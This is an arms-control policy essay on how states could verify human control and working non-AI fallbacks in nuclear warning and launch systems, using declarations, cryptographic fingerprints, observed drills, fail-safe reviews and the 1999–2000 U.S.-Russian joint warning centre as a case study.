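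They are right that no clause on human control removes the danger. With the invented numbers, two states that both keep good safeguards still have a 2% chance of destroying each other within fifty years. That remaining risk is no reason to accept 9.5% until the weapons are gone. The General Assembly's resolution calls for both risk reduction and disarmament, and states that the first is no substitute for the second. The preamble of a treaty could repeat that statement. Kimball also proposes that the five recognised powers freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, which are below 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China and about 96 for Britain and France together. Governments can count most launchers by satellite, so they could check a freeze far more easily than they could check whether a person or a machine had assessed a warning.

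## How compliance could be checked

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images because silos are large, take years to build and stay in one place, but software has none of these properties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can partly work out how a neural network reaches its answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, and a suspicious government would be even harder to convince.

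Inspectors would also need access, which no state will give a rival. A draft treaty on advanced AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let them watch large clusters of AI chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun declared computations. These methods would achieve little at a nuclear command centre. A trained program that sorts radar signals may run on one ordinary computer, so it would barely change the site's power use. Inspectors could rerun it only if the state handed over the program and its sensor data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also expects states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, though this could change as the dangers of AI become more pressing.

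### Three claims

A government that promises human control and a fallback is making three claims, and proof of one does not prove the others:

1. No machine can authorise a launch.
2. The person who decides has real control.
3. The fallback works.

To prove that no machine can authorise a launch, a state would have to account for every route by which an order can reach a weapon. Visitors to an American missile control centre could watch two officers turn their keys and confirm that both are needed. But an airborne crew can also launch those missiles by radio, so the visitors would have checked only one route. A program with a few fixed launch conditions, like Perimeter's, could be installed on almost any computer along the other routes.

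Real control depends on what the leader knows, how much time there is and whether waiting is possible. Other states can check some of this from a distance. For example, they can estimate how many of a state's submarines are at sea, which largely determines whether its leader could safely wait. But they cannot see whether the leader would overrule the software.

A state can show that its fallback works by having a crew use it in front of witnesses.

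### What the tools can show

The easiest tool to use is a declaration, in which a government lists what AI does in its warning, planning and communications systems. Lying carries some risk, because a defector or an intercepted message may later contradict the list. But the list doesn't show how well people supervise the software, and a government can leave things out. A declaration can also mislead by accident. According to Su and colleagues, China uses the term NC3 mainly for command software, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. Both governments could honestly declare that they had no AI in NC3 and mean different things.

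The United States and Russia already have a channel for such messages. A State Department centre has kept a direct line to the Russian armed forces since 1988 and, Time reports, has handled thousands of notifications a year on weapons movements, warhead numbers and exercises. But declarations can stop abruptly. After President Putin suspended Russia's part in the New START treaty in February 2023, Moscow refused to send its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, and Fortune (2023) reported that Washington then withheld its own.

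Incident reports show whether a state notices its failures and admits them. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the United States had four alarms serious enough to bring in senior commanders. A state with similar sensors that reported nothing for ten years would either have much better equipment or be hiding something. Rivals could compare some reports with what they saw, such as bombers starting their engines. But the cause of an incident would usually stay secret, so a government could invent a software fault to explain away a deliberate alert.

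Physical separation is easier to inspect than software. Engineers can build a one-way data link, or data diode, from an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. The link could carry radar data to the fallback officers without letting an AI program elsewhere on the network alter what they see. It could also carry status reports out of a launch network without letting anything in. An inspector could test the device without reading the data that pass through it, but could not rule out a second cable behind the wall, or an officer who reads the AI's conclusion on one screen and types it into another system. A launch network also has to let in the leader's order, and the inspector would have to see a person at that entry point.

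Cryptographic records can show whether a file has changed without revealing its contents. A program called a hash function turns the file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. A state could deposit the fingerprint of its warning software with a neutral body and, after an incident, show investigators the software so they could check it against the fingerprint. The state should add a secret random string to the file before fingerprinting it. Otherwise a rival that suspected the state of using a particular commercial program could fingerprint its own copy, find a match and look for weaknesses to attack.

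The fingerprint does not prove that the computers are running the deposited file, because a state could deposit a harmless program and use another. It also does not show whether the deposited program is any good.

Fingerprints can protect records of human decisions in the same way. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes secure records to help prove that people controlled attacks by armed drones. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expected the risk of exposure to deter cheating if routine inspections and national intelligence backed up the evidence from such records. This approach suits drones, which make many attacks that investigators can examine afterwards. After a nuclear launch there might be no investigators, so the useful records would be those of exercises and false alarms. A state would also have to deposit a fingerprint of its log every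 day, because if it did so only during alarms, a rival could tell when one was happening.

Reaction speed can sometimes reveal automation. An article in Lawfare suggests that sensors could catch autonomous weapons reacting faster than any person could. A nuclear order sent three seconds after a simulated warning would be suspicious for the same reason. But a slower response wouldn't prove that a person had weighed the decision, because programmers can add a four-minute delay to an automatic system, and an officer who approves everything also takes time to press the button.

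States can also let foreign observers watch their crews. In a staged demonstration, the host chooses the room, the crew and the scenario, and can rehearse until nothing goes wrong. The demonstration shows that the state has equipment people can use to do the job, but not that they normally use it. In an observed drill, the visitors make some of the choices, which makes cheating much harder.

### Why a fallback is easier to demonstrate than the absence of AI

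Some invented numbers show how much the visitors' choice matters. Suppose a state has 20 warning crews and has trained only five of them to work without AI. If the host picks the crew, the visitors will always see a good performance. If they draw three different crews by lot, then

chance that all three are trained = 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18 ≈ 0.9%

so they will almost certainly meet an untrained crew. Now suppose the same state has hidden an automatic launch function in one of the 10,000 programs in its command system. Inspectors who examined 100 programs at random would have a 1% chance of finding it, even if they were sure to recognise it. For a 95% chance they would have to examine 9,500, and no nuclear-armed state would open ten.

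The drills are less likely to reveal a problem that affects only a few crews. If 15 of the 20 crews were trained, the visitors would have a 40% chance of drawing three trained crews. Further visits would reduce the chance of seeing only trained crews.

Visitors observing a drill still need to know that no AI is helping the crew, but they only have to rule this out in one room for one afternoon. A concealed program could highlight the right radar track, or someone outside could send the answer to an earpiece. The host could bring several identical simple computers and let the visitors choose one for the crew and another to take apart. It could also prepare 50 sealed scenarios with artificial data, some of them attacks and some false alarms, and let the visitors draw from them. The visitors could then see whether the crew can assess a warning, send a test order and cancel it within an agreed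 time, and no real sensor data would be shown to them.

The claim that a working fallback is easier to demonstrate than the absence of AI holds up well. But a state with a working fallback may still be unsafe. It could also have a secret automatic launcher, or a leader who would ignore the fallback officers in a real alarm and trust the AI.

### Fail-safe reviews

A state's own reviewers can see things that foreigners cannot, including the software, the maintenance records and any hidden ways the backup depends on AI. The United States has carried out two internal fail-safe reviews. President George H. W. Bush's administration set up the first at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, according to Andreasen's *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024). In 1992 the commission that ran that review authorised more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use.

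Congress ordered another review in the defence authorisation act for 2022, which told the secretary of defense to provide for an "independent review of the safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, similar to the earlier one. The Pentagon said it would cover the weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. According to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. NTI, which had worked with Congress on the mandate, gives none of the findings, so other governments can learn little from the review beyond the fact that it took place.

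Three decades between reviews is far too long for software. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) called for reviews that cover AI in every nuclear-armed state. Isabelle Williams argues in it that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement was central to decisions. AI may undermine all three assumptions. Williams also points out that the people who build the most advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expert.

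The European Leadership Network adds questions for the reviewers: whether someone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether it is still clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. The reviewers should also switch the AI off and watch the crews work, since they can arrive unannounced more easily than any foreign observer.

A government that wants a favourable result can choose friendly reviewers, limit what they may examine, or classify the report and ignore it. The risk framework proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would give reviewers a common standard, but one of the agencies that would write it, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, develops military AI. People from outside those agencies should therefore conduct the review. The government could publish the reviewers' names, the questions they had to answer, and how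 many of their recommendations it had accepted and carried out. This information wouldn't help an attacker much, and legislators could use it to ask why a recommendation from three years ago was still open.

Reviews require no treaty or agreement with a rival, so states could begin them immediately. In February 2023, a group of security specialists from the Euro-Atlantic region called on all nuclear-armed states to conduct their own reviews. Since then, the European Leadership Network and a partner organisation in Asia have held workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. These workshops are only an early step towards actual reviews, and they have not involved partners in Russia, Israel or North Korea.

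### The centre in Colorado

American and Russian officers once shared a room to watch for missile launches. In the late 1990s, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read "00" as 1900. American officials worried that this could disrupt Russian warning systems and cause a false alarm, though they did not expect it to launch a missile. Russia had already had a bad scare in January 1995, when a research rocket from Norway looked on radar like a missile launched from an American submarine.

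Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to create a permanent joint warning centre in Russia, but it could not be ready in time. In February 1999, Russia accepted an American proposal for a temporary centre in Colorado Springs (Garamone, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, 1999). Talks broke down that spring over NATO's bombing of Serbia but later resumed. Eighteen Russian officers worked at Peterson Air Force Base from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000 (Steinbruner, *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*). The base is near NORAD's underground headquarters, but the Russians did not work inside the headquarters.

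Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes shifts of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. They received processed American warning data and could discuss any launch with Moscow over a secure telephone line. The two sides had agreed to share only seven facts about a launch:

- the time of liftoff
- the starting point
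- the direction
- the time of impact
- the place of impact
- the type of booster
- whether there was one missile or several

Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999) reported that the Russians would be unable to manipulate the American data. Russia contributed no electronic data but could pass on information by telephone. Some analysts thought Russia wanted to hide how far its warning system had decayed.

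The new year passed without major problems, so nobody learned whether the arrangement would have calmed a real alarm. The arrangement did show that a state could let a rival's officers watch its warning data without opening its command system to them. But the Russians could not check how the Americans had filtered the data. They could have confirmed that American officers saw the same seven facts they did, but they could have learned very little about human control.

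### The centre that never opened

The permanent centre was meant to go further, with both countries supplying data. Clinton and Putin signed the agreement, published as the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), in June 2000. Americans and Russians would staff the centre in Moscow together and exchange processed launch data in nearly real time, if possible. Neither side would say which sensor the data came from. The agreement left the question of taxes for later and did not allow construction to begin until the two governments had settled who would pay for any damage.

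The legal disputes over the planned U.S.-Russian centre went unresolved for years. Steinbruner reports that in 2001 the building stood abandoned on an overgrown lot, where local teenagers reportedly went to drink. In autumn 2006, a settlement on a different project offered a model for resolving the disputes, but by then the United States planned to put missile interceptors in Poland. *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Russian officials said Moscow would not want to reveal details of its warning system if the interceptors went in. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation confirms that the centre was never built.

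The Colorado center succeeded partly because it required so little. It used an existing American base, needed no Russian data and had a closing date, and the two sides had it running within a year of agreeing to it. Governments that want to try observed drills could start the same way, with one host, one building and a fixed end date.

The Moscow centre's safety benefit is less certain. Steinbruner noted that the agreement gave no statistical uncertainties for the data and distinguished only between one launch and several, so officers could not have told a small attack from a huge one. Such limits might have bred suspicion. Podvig (2006) argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that data exchanges could even cause accidents. If Russia's sensors indicated an attack and the American desk reported nothing, Russian officers might conclude that the Americans were hiding it, although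 the centre was meant to help in exactly this situation.

AI would make the problem worse. If an AI program produced the American reports and mistook a satellite launch for an attack, the centre would pass the error to Moscow, where the Russians might take it for independent confirmation. Because the agreement kept the sources secret, they could not have known that the reports came from the same program. Any new centre should label reports that AI has processed and also give both sides information that AI has not processed.

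### Secrets, updates and cheating

Showing a fallback may help an enemy attack it. Visitors who learn that a crew needs six minutes could help plan an attack that allows only five, and those who see which radar the crew relies on will know what to destroy. A host can hide much of this by using artificial data at a training site and telling visitors only whether the crew met an agreed time limit. But each precaution makes the demonstration less convincing. Steinbruner, writing about the Moscow centre, thought the United States could make no real progress on reassurance unless it was willing to give up some secrecy. For a state with few missiles and a single command post, the risk may be too great, in which case its own reviewers would have to do the checking.

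A state can also change its system after the inspectors leave. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that legal reviews of autonomous weapons before deployment are meaningless because machine-learning systems evolve unpredictably in use. That is true of programs that keep learning, but developers can freeze a program after training so that it changes only when someone installs an update. Inspectors who took a fingerprint of the program on each visit could tell that it had been updated, though not what the update did. Changes between visits are much less of a problem when inspectors are checking a fallback. Someone could install an automatic launcher in an evening, but trained crews lose their skills over months and take months to replace, so a successful drill is still fairly good evidence two months later.

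The most common complaint about unverifiable rules is that they bind only the honest. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, note that limits on weapons always raise the fear that a violator will gain an advantage in war. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and warns that agreements without enforcement can do nothing to slow a collapse when trust fails. The 1971 agreement on accidents survived without inspections, but its parties had little to gain from breaking it.

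*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that states usually enforce arms control by reciprocity, so that if one side stops complying, the other does too. But a state can't sensibly threaten to abandon its own fallback procedures, because they protect it. A state could respond to a rival's lapse by ending data sharing or observer visits, but these penalties are mild.

### Duties worth having without verification

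Podvig separates preventing accidents from building confidence, two aims that arms control usually combines. If a state takes its missiles off alert, nobody can launch them by mistake, even if a rival can't see that they are off alert. Podvig prefers to keep their status secret, which would avoid a race to make them ready in a crisis, because an attacker would never know when the other side was exposed. But if the restraint is secret, each government will go on planning against a rival at full readiness, and a new leader can end it without anyone outside noticing.

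The same reasoning applies to most duties a treaty might contain. For each duty, the question is how much an honest state would lose if its rival cheated.

| Duty | What an honest state loses if its rival cheats | Worth having without verification? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a tested fallback | Nothing, apart from the cost, because its own officers can still catch their own false alarms | Yes, even if no other state agrees |
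| Give the leader a source of information without AI | Nothing | Yes, even if no other state agrees |
| Let no machine authorise a launch | Little, if its forces can survive an attack | Yes |
| Report false alarms | Some secrecy, and a false report might mislead it | Yes, if officers check every report against their own sensors |
| Take silo missiles off alert | Little with submarines at sea, possibly its ability to retaliate without them | Yes for states with such submarines |
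| Require human approval for attacks on nuclear command | Speed in a war, when the rival may be attacking faster | Yes as a national rule, but no state should rely on a rival's promise |
| Limit the number of launchers | Military strength | No, but satellites can count most of them |

The requirement that humans approve attacks is the hardest rule to check because cheating brings a real advantage and leaves little evidence. The damage to a radar station looks the same whether an officer or a program chose the target. A state could keep logs of its approvals and deposit cryptographic fingerprints of them, but it would probably release the logs only when they supported its account. States should therefore protect their warning systems as if the rule did not exist. They still have a reason to follow it, since a program that destroys the wrong radar could start a nuclear war that the state using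 it did not want.
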